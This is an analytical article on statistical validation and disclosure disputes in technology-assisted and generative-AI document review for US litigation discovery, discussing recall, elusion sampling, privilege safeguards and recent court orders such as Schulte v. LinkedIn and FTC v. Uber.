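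The model also assumes that the missed documents are a random selection of the responsive ones. Real reviews miss some kinds of documents more often than others, such as bad scans or messages in unusual language. If overall recall is 80% but recall for such messages is only 20%, a fact that appears only in three of them has a 51% chance of being missed, compared with 0.8% under random omission. Roitblat repeated the test on the prejudiced statements with a simulation of CAL and again found every topic, but none was rare enough to test this problem properly. His analysis also excludes the possibility that reviewers may read a document without understanding it. In a bribery case he cites, "chocolates" was a code word for bribes.

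Lawyers often ask him about the decisive document, the "smoking gun". He answers that it should be no harder to find than any other document, and compares a further search to buying a lottery ticket. But even if it is no harder to find, a review with 80% recall has a 20% chance of missing it. If there is a 10% chance that one such document exists, raising recall from 75% to 85% has about a 1% chance of finding it. If the further search costs $22,000, as in the earlier example, it is justified only if the document is worth more than $2.2 million. A document could be worth that much in a large patent case, but not in most disputes over one employee's dismissal.

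Roitblat's analysis assumes a good-faith search, so it does not apply to deliberate omissions. A party could reach 99% recall and still withhold every document about one bribe.

### Must a party prove its recall?

Courts long accepted a lawyer's word that a manual review had been reasonable. Bauer (2018) observes that they were less deferential about TAR, and encouraged or sometimes required parties to disclose how accurate it had been. Schieneman and Gricks argue that under Rule 26(g), a lawyer who signs for a TAR production has made a "reasonable inquiry" only after validating the result statistically. They use recall to judge whether the search was reasonable, and precision to confirm that the party has not buried its opponent in irrelevant documents. They would accept a sample with 95% confidence and a nominal margin of 2 to 5 points, and would require a party to justify stopping short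 of full recall with evidence of its burden.

Small margins of error on richness and elusion can make recall look much more certain than it is. In *Biomet*, the two samples estimated richness to within 0.55 percentage points and elusion to within 0.39. The resulting estimate of recall was 61%, but if the samples were independent, the usual approximation gives a range of about 41% to 81%.

*Comments on "The Implications of Rule 26(g)"* (Grossman and Cormack, 2014) objected to relying on recall in this way. According to Roitblat's summary in *Daubert, Rule 26(g) and the eDiscovery Turkey*, they argued that measuring each review is burdensome and can mislead, so lawyers should rely on scientific studies of the method. They drew on the Supreme Court's criteria for expert evidence in *Daubert*, which include whether researchers have tested and published a technique, what its error rate is, whether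 standards govern its use and whether scientists accept it.

In 2021, Grossman and Cormack restated the argument by comparing recall to a five-year cancer survival rate, which helps a doctor choose a treatment but can't be measured for one patient at the time of treatment. Recall likewise helps compare search methods across many tests, but even an exact figure for one review would not show whether further work would find enough to justify the cost. They add that a court could reject an unreliable method before the search, while a poor recall figure may come too late for a remedy.

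Roitblat replies that measurement is less burdensome than they claim, and that a method that works in the laboratory may not work in a particular case. The Redgrave study supports his second point, since its reviewers used established active learning software and still found only 64% of the responsive documents. But the review's own check didn't detect the failure, so a poorly designed measurement was no better than relying on the process without measuring.

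Grossman and Cormack accept that a sample may reveal a major failure, but say that it "cannot guarantee success". Their own target method, which relies on a sample, reaches at least 70% recall with 95% probability if the coding is correct. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) note in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* that litigants rarely have the independent coding that a valid estimate requires. They built blind coding into a large review in litigation over an insurer's collapse to compare TAR fairly with exhaustive manual review. A lawyer therefore has good reason to choose a tested method and to have someone independent check how it was carried out.

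### Giving important documents more weight

Judge Peck said in *Da Silva Moore* that a cut-off would not work if it left "a tremendous number of highly responsive documents" unproduced. Ordinary recall cannot detect this, but a weighted measure gives more credit for the important documents:

weighted recall = (total weight of the responsive documents found) / (total weight of all responsive documents)

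Suppose 100 of 10,000 responsive documents are important, and each counts as much as 50 of the rest. Two reviews each find 8,000 responsive documents, but the first finds 95 of the important ones and the second finds only 50. Ordinary recall is 80% for both, while weighted recall is 85% for the first and 70% for the second.

The parties would have to agree on the weights, and the producing party may not know which documents matter to its opponent's case. An estimate based on sampling would also depend heavily on luck. If a collection of a million documents contains 100 important ones, only about one in five random samples of 2,400 documents would include any of them.

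Courts have considered both recall and the content of the missed documents, as in the Broiler Chicken case. A worksheet in *BCBSM v. Walgreen*, which Ahmadia and colleagues cite, covers both the number of missed documents and their materiality. The *TAR Case Law Primer* (2023), from the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, describes *Diisocyanates*, an antitrust case in which some defendants had declared their TAR reviews finished. The special master evaluated the results both statistically and by content, and ordered those defendants to review more documents.

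Reading the missed documents in the validation sample also tests Roitblat's claim in the current case, because the parties can see whether these documents add any facts. The test is weak when the sample contains few missed documents. If it contains 20 and none is important, as many as 14% of all the missed documents could still be important at 95% confidence, or about 280 if 2,000 were missed.

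## What does showing non-responsive documents prove, and what does it cost?

A recall estimate does not prove that a production is complete, because the producing party usually codes the validation sample itself. In the running example, the review found 8,000 of 10,000 responsive documents and left the other 2,000 in a null set of 988,000. Suppose the request covers messages about a product's price, the producing party's lawyers decide that discounts are not prices, and 1,500 of the 2,000 missed documents concern discounts. An attorney who codes the sample by the same rule will mark those documents non-responsive. Only about 500 missed documents will then be reflected in the estimate, so recall will appear to be 8,000 out of 8,500, or 94%, when it is really 80%.

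Blind coding does not prevent this, because the attorney shares the original reviewers' interpretation. A larger sample only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong figure. The requesting party would notice the problem if it saw a few of the discount emails, but the producing party withholds them as non-responsive.

### What each kind of disclosure can expose

A requesting party may ask for the non-responsive documents used to train the software, for a random sample of the null set, or only for statistics. The table shows which errors each can expose.

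| What the requesting party receives | Wrong training labels | Missed documents | Narrow reading of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-responsive training documents | Yes | Only those that reviewers read and rejected | Yes, if disputed documents were used for training |
| A random sample of the null set | Only through their effects | Yes, if the sample is large enough | Yes, if the sample contains disputed documents |
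| Statistics alone | No | An estimate of how many, if the coding is right | No |

Annika Martin, a plaintiffs' lawyer, argues for access to the training documents in Trial (2016), a magazine for trial lawyers. Once the defendant's lawyers have coded a training set, she would let the plaintiff's lawyers check the label of every non-privileged document in it and challenge any label they think is wrong. She reasons that the software repeats a labeling mistake throughout the collection, so correcting it is cheapest at the start.

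The argument is strong when reviewers make consistent mistakes. If they label every email they review about discounts non-responsive, the classifier will rank the remaining emails about discounts low. The argument is weaker when mistakes are scattered, because a classifier can partly compensate for them, as S-CAL did in the Redgrave data.

Training documents also reveal little about responsive documents that resemble nothing in the training set. There may also be a great many training documents, because in CAL every document that reviewers read becomes one. In the earlier example of a gain curve, reviewers read 25,000 documents to reach 85% recall, and 16,500 of those were non-responsive. Generative AI review has no training documents in this sense. The nearest equivalents are the prompt and the documents that lawyers used to refine it. Martin's argument is stronger for a prompt, because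 one badly worded instruction can affect every document.

A sample of the null set tests whether the review missed responsive documents, whatever the cause. If the requesting party codes the sample itself, it can detect a narrow reading of the request or a deliberate omission, as well as an error by the software or a reviewer. The sample cannot reveal documents outside the null set, such as those the producing party never collected.

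Disclosing only statistics reveals no non-responsive documents. The statistics can show that a review did badly by the producing party's own standard, or that the sample was too small to support the reported recall. In the discount example, however, the requesting party would see a recall of 94% and have no reason to object.

### The price of random checking

If the null set contains m responsive documents among N, a random sample of n documents misses all of them with a probability of about

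(1 − n/N)^m

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 2,000 missed documents, the requesting party needs about the same sample as in the earlier elusion calculation, 1,479 documents. On average, three of these are responsive and the other 1,476 are not. The price rises steeply as the missing documents become rarer:

| Responsive documents in the null set | Sample for a 95% chance of seeing at least one | Non-responsive documents shown, on average |
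|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,479 | 1,476 |
| 200 | 14,700 | 14,700 |
| 20 | 137,000 | 137,000 |
| 1 | 939,000 | 939,000 |

Checking a random sample of the null set can reveal a large failure, but it is nearly useless against a party that hides a few damaging emails. To have a 95% chance of seeing one particular document, the requesting party would have to see 95% of the null set.

Finding a responsive document in the sample doesn't prove that the review was inadequate either. A review with 80% recall misses a fifth of the responsive documents, and in this example the sample should contain about three of them. If it does, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 400 to 5,900, which puts recall between 58% and 95% even if the count of 8,000 found is exact. The requesting party would have seen 1,476 non-responsive documents and still not know whether recall was poor or excellent.

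Showing the sampled documents to the requesting party lets it check the producing party's coding, but doesn't narrow the interval. Inspecting fewer documents weakens that check. Suppose the producing party wrongly coded all three responsive documents as non-responsive, and the requesting party may inspect a random 300 of the 1,479. The chance that those 300 include at least one of the three is only about 49%. Choosing the documents by calculation instead of at random can reduce the disclosure needed.

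### What the producing party gives up

A random sample of 1,476 documents from a null set could easily include medical details in a message to a manager, a draft contract with another customer or the plans for an unreleased product, even though most of the set is of no interest to anyone outside the company. The people who wrote these documents or are mentioned in them may have nothing to do with the lawsuit.

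The sample may also give the requesting party material for a new claim. Someone suing over a dismissal could come across an email about a safety defect or unpaid overtime. Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan (2022), in *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure*, list this among the risks of letting the requesting party's lawyers do the search, since they might learn facts outside the request. Exposing wrongdoing may benefit the public, but the discovery rules limit a party to material relevant to the claims and defenses in its case.

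Checking for privilege adds a direct expense. In *Jointly Minimizing the Expected Costs of Review for Responsiveness and Privilege in E-Discovery*, Oard, Sebastiani and Vinjumur (2018) point out that lawyers normally withhold non-responsive documents without checking whether they are privileged. Before showing an opponent a sample of the null set, a lawyer has to check it. At $5 a document, the price Oard and colleagues use for privilege review, checking 1,479 documents would cost about $7,400.

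Training documents can reveal the lawyers' reasoning. The labels show how the lawyers interpret the request, and a hand-picked training set shows which subjects they wanted the software to learn. A random sample of the null set reveals much less, because the lawyers didn't choose the documents. A producing party that objects to exposing its lawyers' reasoning therefore has a better argument against showing labels and prompts than against showing a random sample.

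### Searching badly and asking for too much

Gelbach and Kobayashi (2016), in *The Law and Economics of Proportionality in Discovery*, use the term "cross-party agency costs" for the losses that arise because the producing party's lawyer searches on the opponent's behalf. When a request is vague, deciding whether a document is responsive often means deciding whether it would help the other side. They quote Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote in 1947 that discovery was not meant to let lawyers work "on wits borrowed from the adversary".

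Kobayashi (2014), in *Law's Information Revolution as Procedural Reform*, shows that a careless search benefits the producing party. With low recall, the opponent receives less of the useful evidence; with low precision, the opponent has to read more irrelevant documents; and the search costs less. Making the requesting party pay for the search would not remove the first two benefits.

Lawyers can also deliberately manipulate the software. *AI Suppression* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neel Guha, Peter Henderson and Diego Zambrano described at least six ways to do this while appearing to comply. Professional duties and sanctions discourage this, but they work poorly when the opponent cannot see what is missing.

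The requesting party has an incentive to demand too much discovery because its opponent bears most of the cost. In an example from Gelbach and Kobayashi, a plaintiff sues for $100,000 and has a 50% chance of winning. Extensive discovery would raise the chance to 75%, which is worth $25,000 to the plaintiff, but would cost the defendant $30,000. The plaintiff will ask for it anyway. The same applies to a sample of the null set. The requesting party would spend about 30 hours reading 1,479 documents, while the producing party would pay for the privilege review and lose the documents' confidentiality. A plaintiff might demand a sample mainly to make settlement more attractive to the defendant.

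Discovery that costs more than it is worth to the plaintiff can still be worth allowing, because the prospect of it can make companies more careful. Gelbach and Kobayashi continue the example with a construction company that could prevent the $100,000 injury by spending $40,000 on safety. The company will not take the precaution if it expects a lawsuit to cost it $25,000, but it will if it expects extensive discovery to raise that cost to $60,000. They call the example "highly contrived", and it concerns the amount of discovery, not checks on its completeness. But a company that thinks it can hide its worst documents also expects lawsuits to cost less, so it has less reason to be careful.

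Kobayashi proposes that the requesting party code the training documents and pay for the coding. The requesting party would be bad at choosing keywords because it doesn't know the words its opponent's employees use, but to train a classifier it only has to recognize responsive documents. It would also have good reason to train the software well, since poor training would give it fewer useful documents and more irrelevant ones to read. Kobayashi assumes this improvement in accuracy in the model but does not measure it.

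The arrangement would also show the requesting party many non-responsive documents, about 990 in a random training sample of 1,000 at 1% richness. The requesting party might label a document responsive because it suggested a new claim, and the software would then retrieve more like it. The producing party would need to check its opponent's labels, so the problem of trust would remain with the roles reversed.

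Producing parties can cite Principle 6 of the Sedona Conference, which Trial quotes and under which the responding party is "best situated" to evaluate the methods and technology for producing its own files. Since that party knows its files and pays for the search, the principle is a good reason to let it choose between CAL and generative AI review. But knowing the files best also makes it easier to hide something in them, so the principle is a weaker reason to deny the opponent any check on the result.

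The case for disclosure is strongest for documents near the boundary of the request. In the discount example, ten discount emails would reveal the disagreement, but a thousand newsletters and lunch invitations would not. But only the producing party knows where the boundary lies, so if it selects the documents, the requesting party has to trust the selection.

### Protective orders, returned documents and neutral reviewers

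A protective order is a court order that limits who may see certain documents and how they may use them. It can require the requesting party to use a sample only to check the search, keep it confidential and destroy it afterwards. A breach can lead to sanctions. The order works well against open misuse, such as passing a document to a newspaper, but a lawyer who has learned of a safety defect cannot forget it. If the lawyer later asks about safety in a deposition or files a new case, the producing party may find it hard to prove where the idea came from.

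Lawyers-only access, often called "attorneys' eyes only", also keeps the documents from the lawyers' client. This helps when the parties are competitors, because the people who set one company's prices will not see the other's. It offers less protection against new claims, since the lawyers are the people most likely to spot grounds for one. It also makes the check less reliable when only the client would understand a product code or nickname.

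A party that shows a privileged document to its opponent normally risks waiving the privilege, and so losing the right to keep the document out of the case. Federal Rule of Evidence 502 is the main safeguard against this. Under Rule 502(b), an accidental disclosure does not waive the privilege if the party took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. According to Trial, the committee note to the rule suggests that screening with advanced software may count as a reasonable step.

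Rule 502(d) offers stronger protection by letting a federal court order that disclosing documents in a case before it does not waive privilege, in that case or in any other federal or state proceeding. The order can apply even if the disclosing party did not screen the documents carefully, so the parties need not argue later about whether its precautions were reasonable. Parties usually combine the order with a procedure for returning privileged documents.

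An order under Rule 502(d) preserves privilege in the documents disclosed, but the opponent still knows what it has read. The order also doesn't protect trade secrets or private messages that aren't privileged. And making documents easier to recover can make the producing party less careful about disclosing them. Kobayashi makes this point about Rule 502(b), which reduces the harm from overlooking a privileged document and therefore the amount worth spending to find it. Few companies would rely on a Rule 502(d) order to skip privilege review of a sample that contains their lawyers' emails about another pending lawsuit.

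A neutral reviewer avoids most of the disclosure to the opponent. The court or the parties appoint someone independent to code the sample, and this person passes on only the responsive, non-privileged documents. In the running example, the requesting party would receive about three documents and none of the 1,476 non-responsive ones. At 50 documents an hour and the $110 hourly rate from the Kansas case, the review would cost about $3,300. An experienced lawyer would charge more.

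Neutral review is probably the best of these safeguards for a random sample, but the neutral still has to interpret the request. If the neutral also thinks discounts are not prices, the requesting party will never learn that anyone considered the question. The neutral could reduce this risk by describing each kind of doubtful document without revealing its contents, so both sides can argue whether it falls within the request.

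Dong and colleagues consider giving a neutral third party the entire collection. They argue that a duty to hand over everything is easier to enforce than a duty to hand over responsive documents, because a lawyer cannot excuse a missing document by claiming to have thought it was non-responsive. The requesting party could not just send the third party a classifier to run, because it would need the producing party's documents to build one. Sharing a vendor does not make the search neutral because, as Kobayashi explains, the parties still control the nature and scope of their searches, whereas a central master would decide both for them.

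### Putting a price on each mistake

Oard and colleagues' model treats responsiveness and privilege as one decision. The producing party can produce a document, list it in the privilege log or withhold it as non-responsive. One classifier estimates the probability that the document is responsive, and another estimates the probability that it is privileged. For each action, the model multiplies the cost of each possible mistake by its probability, then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost.

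To keep their prices realistic, two lawyers and a technical expert each had an actual case in mind. All three priced a junior reviewer's decision on responsiveness at $1 and a senior lawyer's decision on privilege at $5. Their prices for mistakes varied widely, partly because they were thinking of different cases. The last row of the table multiplies each expert's price for producing a non-responsive document by the 1,476 such documents in the null-set sample.

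| | First expert | Second expert | Third expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing a responsive but privileged document | $600 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Listing as privileged a document that the party should produce | $150 | $10 | $1 |
| Withholding a responsive document | $15 | $8 | $1 |
| Producing a non-responsive document | $5 | $0.03 | $0.10 |
| Showing 1,476 non-responsive documents | $7,380 | $44 | $148 |

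Take a document with a 50% chance of being responsive and a 2% chance of being privileged, at the first expert's prices. The model treats the two chances as independent. The expected costs are

produce: (0.5 × 0.02 × $600) + (0.5 × $5) = $8.50

withhold: 0.5 × $15 = $7.50

Listing the document as privileged would cost far more, so without further information the party should withhold it. A junior reviewer can determine whether it is responsive for $1. The party can withhold a non-responsive document at no risk, while producing a responsive one carries a privilege risk of 0.02 × $600, or $12. The expected cost after the junior's review is therefore half of $12, or $6. This is $1.50 less than the expected cost of withholding the document unread, which is more than the $1 fee, so the junior should read it. If it proves responsive, a senior lawyer should read it too, because $5 removes a risk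 of $12. The model repeats this calculation for every document, and review stops when no further reading is worth its price.

Oard and colleagues tested the model on 199,328 news stories, using 120 pairs of news categories to stand in for responsiveness and privilege. At the first expert's prices, the model's median total cost was $73,000. Full automation cost $94,000, a version of CAL cost $108,000, and full human review cost $248,000. At the second expert's prices, the model was only 2% cheaper than full automation. At the third expert's prices, it assigned no documents to human review. The comparison with CAL favors the model because they ran CAL with the number of human reviews that was best for the model.

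The model also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, that training the classifiers is free and that costs rise in proportion to the number of errors. Molinari, Esuli and Sebastiani (2023), in *Improved risk minimization algorithms for technology-assisted review*, question the last assumption because a few errors may have no consequences while many of the same kind have serious ones. They knew of no other TAR method that combined the cost of review with the cost of mistakes.

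The prices are more useful than the test results for resolving the dispute over non-responsive documents. If showing the sample costs $44 or $148, the producing party's objection is weak, and the privilege review would be the main expense. If it costs $7,380, the objection deserves more attention. But an average price is a poor guide to the cost of showing a sample that includes a trade secret. The model also gives every non-responsive document the same price, privileged or not, so a lawyer's advice about a different lawsuit has the same price as a lunch invitation.

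More seriously, the model minimizes the producing party's costs and does not separately count the requesting party's losses. At the third expert's prices, withholding a responsive document costs $1 and producing a privileged one costs $1,000. Under the model, the party should then withhold a document that is certainly responsive if there is more than about a 0.1% chance that it is privileged. Paying a lawyer $5 to check would cost more than withholding it. Oard and colleagues expect that the two sides will have to agree on the prices, but their interests are opposed on the price of withholding. If they cannot agree, a court would have to make withholding expensive enough to protect the requesting party.

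### When the searcher is a prosecutor

American prosecutors also have to search for evidence that helps the defense. Under the rule from *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 Supreme Court case, they must give the defense, even without a request, any material evidence in their possession that suggests innocence or undermines a prosecution witness. Hartline and colleagues examine what happens when prosecutors use TAR on collections too large to read in full.

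Incriminating emails may share a code word, a date range and a few senders, so a classifier trained on some of them can easily find the rest. Evidence for the defense may be an alibi in one email and a witness's grudge in another, with no words or people in common. If prosecutors train the classifier only on incriminating evidence, it may rank the defense evidence near the bottom.

Hartline and colleagues simulated CAL on artificial data with various arrangements of incriminating and defense evidence. In some arrangements, a single search for both found the incriminating evidence first, so prosecutors might stop before they reached the defense evidence. A separate search for each worked better. Where the law allows only one search, the researchers recommend at least labeling as relevant any defense evidence that turns up, so that the software looks for more. The simulations show that this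 problem can occur, but not how often it does in real cases, because they used neither case files nor commercial software.

Parties in civil cases sometimes check a TAR review by showing opposing counsel some of the documents the software rejected. Hartline and colleagues warn that this may be impossible in a criminal case. For example, prosecutors may lawfully withhold a witness's earlier statements until the witness has testified, so they will not want to show the defense a sample of them before trial. Yet they must find any evidence in those statements that helps the defense and disclose it in time.

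Hartline and colleagues would instead hold the prosecution responsible for any such evidence it possesses and fails to disclose, even if nobody on its team knew about it. Prosecutors would then have a reason to search well, and courts would not have to dictate the method. But the rule would work only if someone later discovered the missing evidence, which Hartline and colleagues acknowledge is rare. A sample of the null set at least lets an opponent look for omissions while there is still time to correct them.

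Some prosecutors avoid the problem by giving the defense the whole collection. Most lower courts that have considered the practice accept it, even when the prosecution does not identify the helpful documents among millions of others. But the defense then sees every irrelevant document and has to do the search itself. A small defense team without good software may never find the document it needs.

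## What have courts made producing parties disclose?

Courts have seldom made a producing party show its opponent non-responsive documents. Producing parties have mostly disclosed them by agreement, starting with the first case in which a federal court approved TAR.

### From shared seed sets to a split

*Da Silva Moore* was a sex discrimination suit against the advertising group Publicis and its public relations firm MSL. In 2012, MSL planned to draw 2,399 random documents for the seed set and correct the software in seven rounds of at least 500 documents each. Its lawyers would then check another 2,399 documents from those the software had rejected. MSL offered to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document its lawyers read. That came to more than 8,000 documents, many of them not responsive to the plaintiffs' requests.

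Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck approved the plan over the plaintiffs' objections to parts of it. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) recall in *When the AI Is the Reviewer* that he pointed to transparency as an answer to the "so-called 'black box' of the technology". Because MSL had volunteered the documents, he did not need to decide whether a court could order a party to hand them over.

The next year, the plaintiffs in *Biomet* asked for the whole seed set after the judge had let Biomet apply keywords before TAR. He denied the request because Rule 26(b)(1) gives a party no right to irrelevant documents, even those used to train the software. Biomet had already produced the responsive documents in the seed set, and he found no authority to make it identify which ones they were. But he urged Biomet to reconsider, and warned that an unexplained refusal to cooperate can make a court wonder what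 a party is hiding.

Peck returned to the subject in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, a 2015 dispute between two mining companies that had also agreed to share their seed sets. He wrote that where parties do not agree, "the decisions are split". He also suggested that seed sets mattered less than the debate implied, especially in CAL, where the first examples soon become a small part of the training. A requesting party could instead look for gaps in the production, ask for a recall estimate, or have someone check a sample of the documents the software rejected. By 2017, the Sedona Conference could list several courts that had encouraged disclosure of seed, training or validation sets, but only one case that required it.

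Peck also ruled on who chooses the search method. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), an employee suing the city for discrimination wanted it to use TAR instead of keywords. Peck agreed that TAR was generally cheaper and better, but he refused to impose it because the producing party may choose any reasonable method, even if a better one exists. Later courts have deferred to producing parties in much the same way on how well their chosen method worked.

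Signs of miscoding can overcome that deference, as they did in *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017). The plaintiffs, who were challenging the city's preference for local residents in affordable-housing lotteries, believed that its lawyers were reading the document requests too narrowly. They pointed to a few documents that the city had coded non-responsive but that looked relevant. The magistrate judge privately read the city's account of its training and found the process adequate. She did not make the city explain the process to the plaintiffs, but she ordered it to give them a sample of 300 non-privileged documents so that they could check the coding.

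### Keywords before the software

Courts have consistently let producing parties narrow a collection with keywords before applying TAR. In *Livingston v. City of Chicago* (2020), women who had applied to be paramedics sued the city for discrimination and objected to its plan to run TAR only on the documents that search terms had retrieved. The judge followed *Biomet* and found the combination reasonable.

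These rulings allow the keyword step without measuring how many responsive documents it misses. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), an antitrust case over the price of a drug, the plaintiffs asked for a sample of the documents that matched no keyword. The defendants instead wanted to discuss further search terms, and only if the plaintiffs had reason to think documents were missing. The judge ordered a sample of about 2,400 documents, enough for a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. The producing party would code the sample and hand over only the responsive documents.

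### *Schulte v. LinkedIn*

*Schulte* is an antitrust class action by subscribers to LinkedIn's Premium service. In 2023 the parties negotiated an interim ESI protocol that required a party to disclose whether it intended to filter out non-responsive documents with TAR. On May 15, 2026, LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs 25 search strings and said it would run Relativity's generative AI tool on the documents that matched. When the plaintiffs asked for more detail, LinkedIn answered that it had used no seed or training set, that the tool would make the final decisions on responsiveness, and that people would review samples from each category of the tool's predictions. The tool had 204,444 documents to classify, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*.

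The plaintiffs wanted the court to forbid the keyword step and make LinkedIn run the tool on the complete files of all 19 custodians. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused in an order signed on June 30. Two custodians' files totaled about 800 gigabytes, so the full set would have been several terabytes, with proportionate costs for processing, hosting and human review. The plaintiffs had also never identified a search string as too narrow. Beeler wrote that their concern "might be warranted" if they had, and gave the two sides 21 days to discuss the strings.

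The plaintiffs were right that keywords remove some responsive documents before the software can find them, but they asked for the most expensive remedy. Coding a sample like the one in *City of Rockford* would have taken about 48 hours at 50 documents an hour, and the results might have given them the evidence that Beeler found they lacked.

They also asked for elusion estimates, the document error rate and the number of people checking the tool's work. Beeler treated this as discovery on discovery. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) gives her two reasons for refusing. First, LinkedIn had already complied with the interim protocol, because the tool was "a form of Technology Assisted Review" and LinkedIn had disclosed it. Second, under *Taylor v. Google*, a 2024 ruling from the same district, discovery on discovery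 requires a "specific deficiency" in the production. Such information is usually irrelevant to the merits, and gathering it is rarely proportional.

The only deficiency the plaintiffs had identified was that 204,444 documents matched the search strings. Beeler had good reason to reject it, because the number of matches doesn't measure how many responsive documents the tool missed.

The effort of calculating the metrics is a weaker reason to withhold them. LinkedIn was already having people review samples from each category, including documents that the tool had marked non-responsive, so it could probably have calculated an elusion estimate in minutes. Toal and colleagues credit LinkedIn's "sampling and validation" with making its process defensible. But the plaintiffs learned only that LinkedIn was taking samples, so they couldn't tell whether the review's recall was 90% or 40%. ComplexDiscovery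 points out that only the producing party has the data to measure elusion, yet its opponent must find a deficiency before it can ask for the figure.

DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) describes *Schulte* as the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final responsiveness decisions. *Schulte* is limited precedent on that point because the plaintiffs never challenged the tool's role, so Beeler did not have to rule on it.

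### *FTC v. Uber*

Two days later, another magistrate judge in the same district ordered more disclosure in the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) case against Uber, which the agency accuses of enrolling customers in a paid subscription without their consent. In March 2026, a magistrate judge had already ordered Uber to produce many internal documents after the FTC complained that it had received only 72, as Atkins (2026) reports in *Uber Must Fork Over Internal Docs In FTC Subscription Fight*.

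Uber then produced about 18,000 documents from its custodians and described this part of the production as 25% complete. The FTC calculated that the total would be about 72,000, which it called "a shockingly low figure". Uber replied that the 25% figure excluded Slack messages and that the total would be closer to 156,000. The two sides also disagreed about why Uber's responsiveness rate was only 10%. Uber attributed it to broad search terms, while the FTC suspected that the reviewers were reading its requests too narrowly.

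The FTC asked the court to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85% and to order a random sample of the training documents that reviewers had marked non-responsive. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson refused to change the target because Uber's production was due in 11 days, but he ordered Uber to hand over 300 non-privileged documents. On the disputed 10% rate, he wrote that "there is no real way to answer that question without data". eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* quotes much of the ruling.

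Uber had argued that its training documents were its lawyers' work product, and cited *Winfield*. Hixson replied that the judge in *Winfield* had ordered the same kind of sample. He added that if coding a document non-responsive made it work product, coding it responsive would too, and no party would ever have to produce anything. That refutes the work-product argument, but it doesn't answer the objection that succeeded in *Biomet*, that irrelevant documents are outside the scope of discovery. The better answer to that objection is that nobody yet knew whether the documents were irrelevant, because the parties were still arguing about it.

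The sample was probably more useful to the FTC than the higher target. Suppose Uber's reviewers mark 10 of every 100 documents responsive, and the FTC would count five more. If the software learns to leave out all documents like those five, 75% recall by Uber's labels means finding 7.5 of the 15 that the FTC considers responsive, or 50%. Raising the target to 85% would increase that share to only 57%, while correcting the labels and keeping the old target would increase it to 75%.

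A sample of 300 is large enough to detect a disagreement of that size. Five of the 90 rejected documents are in dispute, and at that rate the sample should contain about 17 disputed documents. Even if the FTC's reading added only one responsive document per hundred, the sample should contain about three.

The parties also disagreed about where to draw the sample. Uber proposed the software's output, while the FTC wanted the initial seed set, to see whether the problem began there. Hixson chose the seed set because the responsiveness rate had stayed fairly constant, which suggested that the reviewers had been consistent, and because Uber could deliver that sample by July 10, before the production was due. Sampling the seed set suits a dispute over how reviewers labeled documents, but not one over what the software missed.

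### Why did the two requests end differently?

Lawyers have mostly pointed to the ESI protocol. The legal-research company Minerva26 argues in *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) that the interim protocol decided *Schulte*, because it required LinkedIn to disclose only its use of TAR. Berman and colleagues likewise expect courts to defer to a protocol where one exists. The protocol clearly helped LinkedIn, since Beeler concluded that LinkedIn did not have to disclose metrics the protocol did not mention. However, Uber also had a TAR protocol, with a recall target of 75%. Hixson observed that parties who use TAR sometimes exchange training sets and validation results, and he ordered the sample because "that kind of transparency does not exist" between Uber and the FTC.

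The amount each request would have exposed does not explain the difference either. The elusion figure sought from LinkedIn would have revealed no non-responsive documents, while Uber had to hand over as many as 300. If the judges had been trying to minimize such exposure, LinkedIn would have been more likely to lose than Uber.

The evidence explains more, because the FTC had a specific theory, that reviewers were reading its requests too narrowly, and some facts from the production that fitted it, while the LinkedIn plaintiffs had a general distrust of the process. Yet the FTC's evidence was not strong. In the four real matters that Cormack and Grossman measured, between 2% and 33% of the documents that matched the search terms were responsive, so a rate of 10% is unremarkable. Hixson found it enough that the two sides had competing explanations for a known figure and that a small sample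 could help decide between them, and he did not require the FTC to prove that documents were missing. The plaintiffs in *Winfield* had somewhat better evidence and received a sample of the same size.

These two orders don't establish a general rule, because magistrate judges have wide discretion over discovery and neither order binds another court. Hixson might have granted the LinkedIn plaintiffs' request too. Still, the comparison suggests that a requesting party should look for missing email threads or absent custodians, compare the production with documents from other sources, and then ask for a small sample that would test a stated explanation. In a generative AI review, the sample could come from the documents the model marked non-responsive.

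### What parties now write into their protocols

A requesting party may not need evidence of a deficiency if it asks before the search begins. Minerva26 concludes from *Schulte* that a party must negotiate for disclosure because it will not get it later by motion. That is good advice about timing, but judges have also imposed checks on parties that did not agree to them, as the order in *City of Rockford* did. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a copyright suit by visual artists, the parties could not agree on a protocol, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on ESI Protocol; Protective Order; Deposition Protocol* (2025). EDRM's *Court Holds That an ESI Protocol Must be Specific* (2025) reports that the defendants' draft did not mention validation and that the court wanted the protocol to "meaningfully address validation procedures". The same court's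 *Pretrial Order No. 9* (2024) resolved disputes over competing protocols in the passenger-assault litigation in which Uber had to disclose its recall.

Two protocols from July 2026 show how much parties will now agree to. *James v. Cerebras Systems* is a class action by authors who allege that Cerebras, an AI chip maker, trained language models on pirated books. Magistrate Judge Robert Illman entered the parties' protocol about a week after *Schulte*. The Zelis litigation is an antitrust case in Massachusetts against Zelis and several large health insurers. Those parties had disagreed about TAR 1, how to validate search terms and how to validate the review, but they settled all three points and attached a TAR protocol to their *Joint Progress Report* (2026). Boal (2026), in *Electronic Order*, noted the agreement and cancelled the hearing.

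| | Cerebras, rules for AI review | Zelis, TAR protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Large language models and several other kinds of AI | Classifiers that learn from reviewers' coding |
| Numerical standard | Elusion of no more than 3% | Recall of at least 70% |
| Validation sample | About 2,400 documents that the AI excluded | 400 identified as responsive, 400 that a person coded non-responsive and 1,200 that nobody reviewed |
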